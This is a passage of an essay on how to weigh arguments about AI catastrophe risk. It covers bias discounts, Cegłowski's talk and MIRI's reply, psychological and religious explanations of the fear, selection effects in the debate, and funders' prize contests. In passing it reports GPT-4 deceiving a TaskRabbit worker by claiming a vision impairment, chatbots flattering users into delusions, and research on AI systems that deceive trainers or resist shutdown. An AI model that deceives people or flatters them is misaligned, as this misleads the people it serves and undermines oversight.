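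2. *Does the same argument work with its sign reversed?* If safety researchers have an interest in a high estimate, developers who want to sell AI systems have an interest in a low one. When an argument works equally well in both directions, a critic can't apply it only to opponents. The two biases need not be equal, but then the critic's case rests on the difference between them, and that is what needs evidence.

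3. *Has the reader checked the argument directly?* A discount applies only to what she is taking on trust. An engineer who has worked through the argument about shutdown and a novelist who has only heard of it may therefore be right to apply different discounts to the same expert. Even the engineer has to consider what the expert left out.

4. *How large is the effect?* A bias can be real, one-sided and relevant to everything the listener takes on trust, and still be small. If it raises the chance of a false alarm from 0.2 to 0.25, an estimate of 17% falls to 14%. To justify a fall from 17% to 6%, it would have to make false alarms more than three times as common.

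## Explaining the belief as psychology or religion

Maciej Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) explains the fear of AI partly as a kind of religion. He gave it at a web conference in Zagreb, and MIRI answered it in 2017. It is a good test case because he kept his objections to the argument separate from his objections to the people who believe it, and because ten years have passed since he made them.

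He was arguing against a 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Cegłowski reduces Bostrom's case to six premises, from the fact that thinking minds exist to the claim that a machine would redesign itself repeatedly at electronic speed. MIRI praised this summary but corrected a detail. Bostrom holds only that self-improvement would help with many goals, not that every intelligent system will want it.

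Cegłowski then asks the audience to imagine strangers at the door in robes and beads who believe that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour's conversation, their case seems irrefutable. Someone who takes the inside view judges the case on its merits and is convinced, while someone who takes the outside view notices that the strangers live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they are a cult. Cegłowski thinks that losing an argument to believers in superintelligence proves little, because they are often brilliant and can out-argue almost anyone.

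He nevertheless offers eleven inside arguments by MIRI's count, though some are only anecdotes. In one, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to cull emus in the 1930s, but the emus scattered and the cull failed. MIRI replied that repeated encounters favour the cleverer side, as with rats, which people used to fight with clubs and now fight with poison and birth control. MIRI's argument is stronger, since Australia had sent only a handful of soldiers, but neither story shows how probable an AI catastrophe is.

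One of the eleven arguments supports a higher estimate of the risk. Cegłowski observes that people can't build a secure webcam, and asks how they could write flawless values into a machine that keeps rewriting itself. He meant to mock the plan for making superintelligence safe, but if the plan is hopeless and somebody builds the machine anyway, the risk goes up. MIRI agreed that nobody should try to get everything right at the first attempt, and recommended systems that have limited tasks and that people can correct.

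### Scoring the inside arguments after ten years

Four of the inside arguments made claims that a reader in 2026 can compare with real AI systems.

Cegłowski's most successful argument was about how AI would learn. He said that AI was advancing because researchers poured enormous amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks, not because algorithms were improving themselves. He added that the results were opaque, with no obvious part to adjust. Companies went on to make chatbots in much this way. The journalist Sigal Samuel's Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* describes how they feed a model huge quantities of text until it can predict the next word, without anyone understanding exactly how the resulting numbers solve problems. MIRI had replied to Cegłowski only that he might be right or wrong, and that research should start early either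 way.

Cegłowski took the opacity of AI systems as a reason for calm, since a machine with nothing obvious to adjust could hardly keep adjusting itself. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, conclude from the same opacity that nobody knows how to steer such a machine. Cegłowski was right that the technology is opaque, but that doesn't settle whether opacity should raise or lower an estimate of the risk.

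His argument about what an AI could do without a body was weaker. He argued that Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, and that an AI on a server would likewise have to get everything it wanted by talking. MIRI replied that an AI with an internet connection could trade shares, rent computers and hire staff, including someone from the errand service TaskRabbit to catch the cat. OpenAI's 2023 report on its GPT-4 model describes a similar test. The model messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said it had a vision impairment. Researchers had helped the model, so the test did not show it escaping on its own, but it did get a person to act by talking.

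Samuel's essay also describes chatbots that flattered users into delusions, convincing some that they were messiahs or had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Nobody had trained the chatbots to do this. Cegłowski also argued more broadly that a large advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee control over a creature that resists. These cases don't test that claim, because neither the worker nor the users were resisting.

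His argument from childhood has failed. He reasoned that because more intelligent animals take longer to grow up, people would have to look after an AI for decades before it could do much. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, and after three days of training it beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. MIRI had already cited that earlier program, but wrongly supposed that it had played about as many games as Lee, when it had played millions. MIRI's other example is better. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 250 days a year will see 100,000 in twenty years. Britain's National Health Service handles that many visits in under four hours, so a system trained on one year of its records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of practice.

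Self-improvement is harder to score. Cegłowski pointed out that he could not find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he was the best neurosurgeon in history. MIRI answered that software can patch itself and restart, or write a successor. AI systems such as AlphaEvolve now do some of the work of building their successors, so the operation that Cegłowski thought impossible may also be unnecessary. Whether the process can run without people is the point that Klainerman disputes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a system that can match the employees of an AI laboratory sometime in 2027, according to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

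MIRI's reply also contained a doubtful forecast, that AI systems would be ambitious by default because "maximize this" is easier to specify than "be lazy". Chatbots begin by imitating human writing, which gives them no single quantity in the world to maximise, although developers later reward them for scoring well on tasks. Anyone who relied on either side's picture in 2017 should have revised their view since. In particular, a reader who thought the risk was low because machines would need a long childhood no longer has that reason.

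### Whether the outside arguments could have been scored

Cegłowski presented most of his outside arguments as being about what an obsession with AI does to the technology industry and its culture, not about the probability of catastrophe. He argued that believers multiply astronomical numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities until malaria and poverty look unimportant, and that they acquire a hero complex. He also said that some start to behave like the scheming machine they fear. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI.

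All of this could be true without making AI any safer. If the people building AI are grandiose and hungry for power, they may also be careless, which is a reason to estimate a higher risk. MIRI remarked that nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear security by asking whether Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, had an impressive temperament.

One outside argument could be checked against later developments because it was about the evidence. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it with the technology of 2016, and MIRI conceded that this was a huge problem. Researchers can now test whether real AI systems deceive people or resist being switched off, so the complaint is much weaker.

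The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar complaint, which the blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He accused people worried about AI of a "bad epistemic habit" of starting with a few assumptions and continually adding dubious ones. He also said that the same people belong to the rationalist and effective altruist movements. Readers can check the complaint about assumptions by estimating how likely each step of an argument is, without considering anyone's habits or affiliations. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of holding given the steps before it, the whole argument has a 33% chance of holding. At 50% a step, it has a 3% chance.

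In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, and the two argued over whether such remarks are personal attacks. Pinker declined the debate, denied having attacked anyone, and listed his arguments. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing about AI "dishonorable". Each has a definite view about AI that the other could dispute. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, gives Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction as between one in five and one in three.

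### The comparison with religion

One of Cegłowski's outside arguments is that belief in superintelligence "really is" a form of religion. In his account, believers imagine a machine that is all-powerful, all-knowing, and either benevolent or the Devil, and they say that the end is near and that they need money. He counts four ways in which superintelligence promises eternal life, including medical nanotechnology and reconstructing the dead from other people's memories. In his view, an atheist can accept all this without first believing in God.

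The likeness is real, but likenesses are easy to find. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that Silicon Valley's capitalists fear a machine that will stop at nothing because they will stop at nothing themselves. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Alexander replied that the same reasoning could explain black holes, which do exist, as something famous physicists imagined because they themselves suck resources away from the humanities. He also pointed out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed the fear before Silicon Valley's capitalists took it up.

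A critic who wants to discount the belief because it resembles religion has to claim that religious appetites cause it. Cegłowski claims this when he says that the arguments appeal to religious instincts and are hard to dislodge once people accept them. This would be a good reason for doubt if, for example, people with a stronger wish for immortality gave higher estimates of the probability of catastrophe after reading the same arguments, but he offers no such comparison. MIRI replied that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that one has to look at their results to tell them apart.

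The comparison with religion has an advantage over many psychological explanations because it casts doubt on hopes about AI as well as fears. Someone who distrusts visions of a machine Devil because they satisfy a religious appetite should also distrust promises that AI will abolish death. If the appetite is real, it leads people to overestimate the likelihood of both extremes and underestimate that of ordinary outcomes.

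Cegłowski's image of believers in robes raises a further difficulty, because critics have changed how they describe the believers. In 2016 the believers looked like eccentrics. MIRI replied that the worry looked respectable even on the surface, and listed Hinton and other established AI researchers. By October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball was making nearly the opposite complaint. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he objects that commentators trust the technology's makers and hardly examine where their claims come from. He regards the danger as a myth that the industry has cultivated. Either description may fit some people. But if worried outsiders look like a cult and worried insiders look like an industry promoting itself, nobody could have raised the alarm without looking suspicious.

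### Failed prophecies and the choice of comparison

The robes make sense as evidence because of a track record. Many small sects have announced the end of the world and it is still here. The trouble is that AI warnings also resemble other things, whose records are different. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a record into a probability. If *s* out of *n* similar predictions came true, the estimate for the next one is

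*(s + 1) / (n + 2)*

The records below are invented, but they show how much depends on the choice of comparison.

| What the AI warning is compared with | Invented record | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of the end by small sects | 0 of 200 came true | 0.5% |
| Fears that a new technology would end civilisation | 0 of 20 came true | 4.5% |
| Scientists' warnings of a serious new hazard | 4 of 10 came true | 42% |

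The bottom figure isn't a probability of extinction, since the scientists who were right about damage to the ozone layer weren't predicting extinction. A critic who picks the top row and an activist who picks the bottom one have each largely determined their conclusion before looking at any numbers. To defend their choice, they have to explain how AI is relevantly similar to the cases in that row, which requires arguments about AI itself.

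Counts of failed doomsday predictions need care, because some disasters may have been prevented. Valentine, a writer on LessWrong, recalls his parents listing the terrors of their lifetimes: air that would be unbreathable by the 1970s, a population collapse, the millennium bug, and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. The Mayan prophecy plainly failed. But programmers spent years repairing computers before 2000, so the lack of a disaster that year doesn't show that the warnings about the millennium bug were baseless.

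The record of extinction predictions is also peculiar because anyone who reads it will find that they all failed, however good they were. A correct one would have left no readers. This doesn't excuse failed warnings of famine or poisoned air, which would have left plenty of survivors to record that they came true. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) draws a modest conclusion, that past mistakes can't justify dismissing every such worry. Those mistakes still justify starting with a low estimate of the risk.

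Cegłowski's own opening example shows the next step, which is to examine the danger itself. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, somebody at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself, rather than asking how often people had predicted the end of the world, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski attributes their confidence to laws of physics that were simple and fairly well understood. Even such laws did not always prevent mistakes. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls that the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected 6 megatons in 1954 and got 15. Nobody has comparable laws for AI, so reassurance about it deserves less confidence than the Los Alamos calculation did.

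Much of what people call the outside view does not use a record of similar past events. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* lists the ways he had heard people use the phrase. It originally meant reference class forecasting, which predicts an event from how often similar events happened in similar situations. By his account, people also used it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and finding an idea too weird. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his "outside" and "inside" lists. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

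Kokotajlo worries that people give the other methods more credit than they deserve. Forecasting research supports the use of reference classes. It doesn't show that someone who says "this community is biased, so I'll halve the number" has good evidence for halving it, particularly if they chose the size of the adjustment by intuition and didn't look for bias on the other side. Kokotajlo still thinks each method has its place, including the distrust of weirdness, and asks only that people name the one they are using. He later co-wrote a very alarming forecast about AI, but this advice helps sceptics as much as anyone, because a critic with a real set of comparable cases can present it as strong evidence against the visitors in robes.

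### Fear as a symptom

Valentine's explanation of AI fears is more personal than Cegłowski's and draws on his own experience. He co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. In his LessWrong profile, he describes discovering in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine suggests that many very clever people may have been hurt in infancy, before they had any concept of a person or an object. In his account, pain that early affects how they see the whole world, and as adults they can express it only by describing the world as horrifying. Friends who agree that it is terrifying give them something close to comfort, but not comfort itself, so the descriptions have to become more frightening. Valentine compares the result to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to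 rise for ever but actually repeats in a loop. He doesn't insist on the details, and he thinks AI does pose a real problem.

He also proposed that people stop and reconsider if, in January 2028, the situation felt much as it had in mid-2025, dire and getting worse, with human-level AI still seeming imminent. He wanted them to commit to this in advance because he expected them to find new reasons for alarm when the time came.

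The replies showed that the date was badly chosen. One commenter put the most likely period for people with reasonably short timelines at about 2032 to 2037. Someone might give a 20% chance that human-level AI arrives before 2028, 70% that it arrives later and 10% that it never does. If it hasn't arrived by 2028, her probability of "never" rises to 10/80, or 12.5%, which is too small a change to alter how she lives. Another commenter added that a delay is weak evidence about how dangerous the machines will be when they arrive. Valentine accepted that he had misjudged what people were predicting, and asked what else they could look for.

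The best suggestion was to compare what people talk about with what matters. Arrival dates are gripping, but the commenter thought they got more attention than their importance to strategy justified. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, is useful but does little to stir a sense of doom. A community driven by feeling should therefore talk too much about dates and too little about interpretability. The commenter's impression was that feeling drives most of the community, but not all of it. Someone could test that impression by counting posts and working hours, without waiting for 2028.

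Another reader said they would lower their probability that current methods lead to superintelligence from 80% to 70% if no AI wrote a groundbreaking scientific paper before 2027. AI has since produced such work, including the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so that reduction doesn't apply.

Valentine had guessed that by 2028 people would be saying that timelines were a little longer than they once thought. Within weeks, an author of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI exterminates humanity, replied that his own had lengthened by about a year. In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier again, so the deadline has not steadily retreated. The change does fit Valentine's other prediction, that things would look ever more dire, but they would also look that way if the danger were real and approaching. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports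 on an earlier period of lengthening timelines, when one expert explained that human-level AI at any time in the next thirty years would still matter enormously. Her unchanged urgency fits Valentine's theory, but a sensible person would also feel it about a large danger thirty years off.

Several readers disliked the approach, and one called it too much like Bulverism. The charge is only partly fair, because Valentine looked for ways he might be wrong and never claimed that the fear was false because of its origin. But he had trouble explaining why trauma in particular deserved attention. One commenter thought that a gloomy outlook helps people avoid dealing with overdue bills and dirty dishes. Another, who claimed to be more traumatised than most of the community but expected AI to take much longer, suspected that people want company. Each explanation would account for the same alarm, so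 it is hard to have much confidence in any of them.

### Doom as a worldview

Samuel looks for the source of the disagreement in people's worldviews. She read Yudkowsky and Soares and found their case alarmingly compelling, then read people who regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity, and found them compelling too. She compares the experience to the drawing that can look like a rabbit or a duck, but not both at once. She trained in philosophy and can usually weigh an argument against its rival, so she took her difficulty here as a clue that these were two worldviews, each made of assumptions, ways of reading evidence, and values that support one another.

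Her title suggests that a worldview is less than an argument, but she recommends taking each story apart to look for a faulty piece, which is object-level work. She also applies the label "worldview" to both camps. It suits Soares, who told her that his probability of extinction was "above 95 percent" and that "risk" was the wrong word for it. It is a much poorer fit for the many researchers who answer 5% or 10%, since they evidently see some plausibility in both stories. They treat the two stories as possibilities to weigh, and a reader who finds both convincing could do the same by giving each a probability.

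### Explaining the people who dismiss the risk

Psychology can explain calm about AI risk as easily as fear of it. Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual because it always has, which leads some people to stay at home when officials tell them to evacuate. The absurdity heuristic is the habit of rejecting a claim because it sounds ridiculous or resembles fiction. When Wennerberg asked at a book talk why protesters against data centres and people worried about extinction had so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. He thinks few people outside a small community take the prophecies of extinction seriously.

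Cegłowski skilfully used the same reaction. He imagines a robot comedian that improves itself over a weekend until its jokes are fatal, and humanity dies laughing. He openly calls this a caricature, designed to "vaccinate" listeners against Bostrom's argument. The story is very funny, but it would be just as funny if Bostrom were right. People might also have laughed in 2016 at a prediction that computers would solve famous problems in mathematics within ten years.

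The deeper explanations can also be applied to people who dismiss the risk. Valentine's father believed that people who cannot face their own deaths project the fear onto the world and see catastrophes everywhere, but such people might equally refuse to think about extinction. Alexander, after rejecting Chiang's theory of projection, joked that a science fiction writer would of course see science fiction everywhere. Valentine's critics found his hypothesis hard to falsify, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same objection to the case for catastrophe in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It is fair to ask Yudkowsky and Soares for testable claims, and equally fair to ask anyone who is sure that society will adapt.

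### How much these explanations can move an estimate

Arguments from religion, trauma and normalcy bias tend to rely on observations that would be likely whether the risk was high or low. A real threat to everybody would also produce urgency, appeals for money and hopes of rescue. Suppose a movement resembling a religion had a 90% chance of forming if the risk were low and a 70% chance if it were high. The likelihood ratio would be 0.78, which would lower a 5% probability that the risk is high to only about 4%. Widespread indifference is similarly weak evidence of danger, because people would ignore a harmless technology too.

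Each explanation for why people believe the risk is large has a plausible counterpart for why others believe it is small, so a critic needs evidence that one is stronger. Fear may spread more easily than calm, or far more people may be complacent than afraid, but none of the writers above measures either.

These explanations matter most where readers have to trust the author's judgment, mainly when the author goes from plausible steps to a probability. An author's mood is therefore a better reason to question Soares's 95% than to question the steps behind it, and it is an equally good reason to question a very confident 0.1%.

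The size of the effect depends on how many people it affects. The commenter guesses a majority, so suppose that 60% of the worried community would sound the alarm whatever the evidence, while the rest would do so with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. An alarm from a random member then has a likelihood ratio of 0.92/0.68, or about 1.4, and raises a 5% prior to only 7%. But a listener who can tell which members respond to evidence should listen to them instead. Their alarm still has a ratio of 4 and raises the same prior to 17%, however anxious the others are.

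## Selection effects in which arguments are made and heard

The written case for AI catastrophe could be lopsided even if everyone who contributed to it was calm, honest and careful, because people who think a danger is imaginary seldom spend years writing about it. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when some people or arguments are more likely than others to reach us. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Nuño Sempere gives it as one of his main reasons for distrusting very high estimates of the risk. He knew the community he was writing about from the inside, as a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety who had once been involved in a rationality camp for young people.

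He thinks AI is an important risk, but he complains about people who treat catastrophe as nearly certain. At one social event he met someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 96% by 2070. That person had done badly on a calibration test, which checks whether the things someone calls 80% likely are true about 80% of the time.

### Sempere's grounds for doubt

Sempere distrusts long chains of reasoning that rely on imperfect concepts. He gives the example of Georgism, the proposal to fund government entirely from a tax on the value of land. The usual argument for it seems conclusive, because nobody can respond to the tax by making less land. But somebody has to measure what the land alone is worth, and that may introduce inefficiency. He thinks early writers on AI had a similar problem. They imagined a machine with an explicit goal that rewrote its own code, and he can't tell how many of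 their worries apply to systems that learn from data. He accepts that an arbitrarily intelligent machine would be very dangerous, but doubts that we can infer much from this about the machines of the next few decades.

Sempere also noticed that people who break the argument into steps and multiply the probabilities, as Carlsmith did, tend to get lower estimates of the risk. Soares had argued that this method is biased towards low answers. Sempere felt social pressure to accept that explanation, but thought he should also give some weight to the possibility that the estimates are low because a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong.

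Another ground for scepticism is how the community persuades people. Sempere observes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates. He also thinks that taking people out of their normal lives for long periods, as the camp did, makes them receptive to strange ideas "whether they are right or wrong". If so, these conversions are almost no evidence for the ideas (a likelihood ratio close to 1). He calls this a personal update that may not generalise, and reports an instructor's reply that the camp had been trying to correct the problem since 2019.

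His remaining reason is that a small, intelligent community has spent a great deal of time producing convincing arguments about advanced AI, and he knows of no community that has spent as much time looking for counterarguments.

Sempere put the chance of doom at about 10%, and called figures of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes "probably just incorrect". He also gave about a 40% chance that by 2070 people would be able to build advanced power-seeking AI at a feasible cost. If both figures cover the same period, and doom requires such systems, his estimates imply about a one in four chance of doom if such systems become feasible. He disagreed with the people he criticised partly about timing. A reader who accepts the one in four, but now thinks such systems are 90% likely to be feasible by 2070, should put the chance of doom at about 23%, even if she shares all his doubts about the community.

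He acknowledged that he had started the essay from a feeling of unease, so his reasons might be rationalisations, and that he was partly arguing against views he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019 that perhaps nobody still held.

### How the written record tilts

Suppose a hundred able people hear the case for AI catastrophe, and ninety find it absurd while ten find it plausible. The ninety go back to their own work. They could explain their doubts if asked, but they have thought about the subject for an afternoon at most. The ten make careers of it. They read one another's drafts, hear the common objections hundreds of times, and write careful replies. Some years later, a newcomer finds a large, detailed literature supporting the case and only a few newspaper columns against it, which the ten have already answered. She would find this imbalance whichever group was right.

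Sempere quotes a fellow forecaster who compares this selection effect to Christian apologetics. Many more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it, so even a fair-minded reader of both sides will often conclude that the defenders have the better replies. The forecaster guesses that libertarians and Marxists have the same experience of knowing devastating objections that their opponents have never heard of. Sempere remembers taking a while to understand Aquinas's five proofs of God and to see why, in his view, they fail. He says Aquinas wrote them for priests who might be doubting, and that the proofs did reassure them.

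The forecaster also offers TalkOrigins, an online archive of replies to creationists, as a counterexample. The defenders of evolution who built it had an answer to everything too, and they were right. A lopsided literature is therefore no reason to think its conclusion is false, though it does weaken the claim that anyone who examines the arguments will see which side is winning.

Facts outside the archive distinguished the biologists from the apologists, since most biologists had never argued with a creationist and accepted evolution because it explained what they found in their own work. The forecaster suggests looking for similar signs in the AI dispute, such as which way people's views move as they become better informed, provided they didn't take up the subject because they were already worried. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, says, for example, that its founders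 set out to build advanced AI as fast as possible, and that Yudkowsky came to fear it within the first few years. Selection for fearful people can't explain that change of mind, though it is only one case.

According to the forecaster, the comparison with apologists becomes more troubling when the people who walk away are capable and well informed. The strongest case for scepticism may then never be published. If the doubters had to explain themselves on the spot, their arguments would probably be weak, but after years of work those arguments might be as strong as the other side's.

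### Losing the doubters one step at a time

The economist Philip Trammell explains in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* how this filter can make believers feel secure. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and each person misjudges the strength of those arguments by a random amount. Those who find them too weak drop out. The rest raise objections and hear a second round in reply, and so on. After several rounds, most of those still listening believe the claim.

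Suppose a thousand people start, there are five rounds of argument, and each round convinces 70% of its listeners while the rest leave. The number remaining falls to 700, 490, 343, 240 and then 168. Of the 240 who heard all five rounds, 70% are believers. But if all thousand had stayed and judged each round in the same way, only 17% would have accepted the whole case. The 70% figure describes only the last round, so anyone judging the whole case also has to count the people who left earlier.

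Doubters also reject different steps of the argument, perhaps the second or the fourth, and most people who have considered any one of these steps accept it. Believers can therefore say truthfully that most people who know the arguments agree with them, and that almost everyone who knows the reply to a given sceptic's objection rejects that objection. Sempere had heard enthusiasts remark that every newcomer has a unique reason for disbelief, and that they can talk each one out of it. Trammell's model predicts that believers will have this experience whether or not their claim is true.

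One LessWrong user applied such a filter openly, paying attention only to people who had shown that they could reason seriously about strange futures. The user could think of hardly anyone among them who put the risk below 10%. Another user replied with several names, and added that he had never shown that he could reason seriously about tax policy, because he thought other subjects mattered more. Someone who thought tax policy was overwhelmingly important, he argued, could dismiss his opinion on the same grounds.

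Noosphere89 (2025), who reposted Trammell's argument on LessWrong, concluded from it that arguments can provide only very limited evidence. One reader objected that how well the critics argue is informative. This reader had become more worried about AI over four years, partly because the critics they read missed the main points. Such mistakes are only weak evidence, because we would also expect them under Trammell's model, where a critic who gave up at the second step of an argument has never heard the fourth and will write about it badly.

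Another reader objected that if believers merely happened to pass every hurdle, a sixth round should lose 30% of them, or about 50 of the 168. In practice, though, people with unusual beliefs are hard to dissuade. This suggests that believers and doubters differ in some lasting way, such as how plausible they find the whole subject, and not only in their luck at each step. If so, more than 17% of a random group would accept the whole case, but agreement among those who remain would be even less informative, since most of them would have been sympathetic from the start.

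Selection also affects which views are common among AI researchers. Those who decide that the technology is too dangerous to build may leave, as Hinton left Google, and those who stay will be less worried on average. Bensinger considers the selection of views within machine learning the most important of these effects, because the profession is much larger than the community worried about AI risk and outsiders naturally defer to the profession.

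### When one side does ten times the work

How badly a tilted record misleads a reader depends on how much work each side has done. Suppose there are exactly 100 good arguments for worrying about AI and 100 equally good arguments for not worrying. In a year of work, a researcher comes across one of their own side's arguments at random, which may be one that colleagues have already found. After *n* years of work, a side will on average have found

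*100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)*

different arguments. The worried side always does ten times as much work as the sceptical side. Suppose also that the arguments are independent, and that each has a likelihood ratio of 1.05 in favour of its own side. A reader who starts at 5% and hears all 200 should stay at 5%, because they cancel out. The last column gives her estimate if she hears only what the two sides have found and takes it at face value.

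| Years of work, worried side | Years of work, sceptical side | Arguments found, worried side | Arguments found, sceptical side | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 8% |
| 100 | 10 | 63 | 10 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 24% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 99 | 5% |

If one side has put in 100 years of work and the other 10, the reader's estimate rises from 5% to 41%, even though the full evidence is perfectly balanced and nobody has misled her on purpose.

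Bensinger made a good reply to this kind of worry in the comments on Sempere's essay. He argued that a tenfold difference in effort matters much less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth, because few are left to find by then. The bottom row supports him, but his reply works only if the side that has done less work has also found most of its arguments. When the worried side has done 100 years of work and the sceptics 10, the worried side has found nearly two-thirds of what it could find and the sceptics only a tenth, so the reader is still badly misled.

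Nobody has measured where the real dispute stands. Bensinger thought people might have put more total effort into arguments against AI risk than into arguments for it, but that the effort was shallower, the kind needed to win a conversation at work or fill a newspaper column. If he is right, sceptics may have found nearly all the quick arguments and few of those that take years to develop. New AI systems also make some arguments obsolete and lead to new ones, so both sides have to search again.

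A reader can still learn from how many different good arguments each side has found relative to its effort. If ten years of sceptical work produced ten, there are probably many more to find. If it kept producing the same two, there are probably few others, which is some evidence for the worried side. The reader has to judge whether the arguments really are different, since a long list may contain one idea in many forms. The blogger segyges says in *against doom and pause ai*, a sceptic's reading list, that having many arguments is no merit in itself. The list therefore includes only items that overlap little, each of which would considerably strengthen the case for doom if it were wrong.

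Some people who worry about AI risk have also written arguments for worrying less. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace sets out the argument for catastrophe premise by premise and then looks for gaps in it. When Sempere observed that MIRI paid Bensinger to communicate its research while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to answer him, Bensinger pointed to a list he had written of reasons to worry less. Another commenter doubted that a single post was much of a rebuttal, since Bensinger and MIRI had written far more about the risks.

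### What could still change a sceptic's mind

Bensinger warned Sempere that a reader can be so suspicious of worried people that nothing they write raises her estimate of AI risk. If they publish mostly arguments for worry, she concludes that they are holding back the arguments against, and if they publish as many of each, she concludes that they can't really believe the risk is high. He added that one would also expect to see many arguments for AI risk if the arguments were correct and people had accepted them for that reason.

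Sempere had raised a similar worry at the end of his essay, that he might have made himself unable to learn from other people's arguments. He told Bensinger that he didn't suspect anyone of hiding anything, and that the many proofs of God produced in the Middle Ages can be explained without a conspiracy. Experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still persuade him, but vague arguments would persuade him much less. To get around the problem, the essay also suggests trying the latest AI systems, deferring to people he trusts for independent reasons, and checking which ways of thinking best predict progress in AI.

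Predictions are especially useful here because their accuracy doesn't depend on how many essays a community writes about them. Sempere's fellow forecaster had given examples of capable people who disengage from the case for AI risk, including neuroscientists who doubted that adding layers to a neural network would produce the relevant abilities and engineers who found progress slow. Events since 2023 have been strong evidence against both views, so Sempere's own advice implies giving less weight now to people who disengage for those reasons. The forecaster also mentioned policy specialists who expect AI to be safe by default, and progress in AI capabilities hasn't settled whether they are right.

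Sempere expected the imbalance to affect his own essay. He had spent a few days on it, and the AI safety community could easily put several weeks into arguing against it.

### Paying for the other side

If sceptics don't write because they have better things to do, paying them might help. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried this on a large scale in September 2022. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if human-level AI arrived by 2070. They offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved this figure to 7% or to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. A critique that became the standard one could win $200,000 without moving the figure that far.

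The FTX Future Fund's staff expected entrants to their prize competition to doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake, so they arranged for a jury of superforecasters to recommend extra prizes for entries that the fund had wrongly passed over. They also wanted to test the theory that experts could readily explain what is wrong with this sort of futurism but "can't be bothered" to engage with it. The theory was never tested, because FTX went bankrupt less than two months later. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead warned entrants that nobody was likely to pay them.

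Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller successor contest. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered six prizes totaling $225,000. The judges were employees whose estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe, if human-level AI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it uncovered considerations that changed a judge's beliefs.

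The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the judges were all insiders. He said a foundation that wanted to advance understanding of a subject would ordinarily put one or two of its own people on the panel and fill the rest with outside experts. Schukraft shared his concern about groupthink and admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview. But he wanted the contest to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, and thought outside judges would find it harder to represent the organisation's point of view. That is a fair defence of the contest as a way to inform a funder, but it also means that outsiders can't learn much from the result about how good the sceptical arguments were.

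*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners, most of them sceptical, from 135 entries. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared one first prize of $50,000 for an argument that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI within thirty years. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution provides no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly improve faster than its good behaviour. David Wheaton, who won a second prize, estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems will deceive their trainers by default. The remaining prizes went to Zach Freitas-Groff for estimates from reference classes, Michael Cohen for a case that AI which imitates people is probably safe, and Alex Bates for an analysis of uncertainty in AI forecasts. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting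 Research Institute for a 2022 tournament, whose results it called the best recent challenge to its view of AI.

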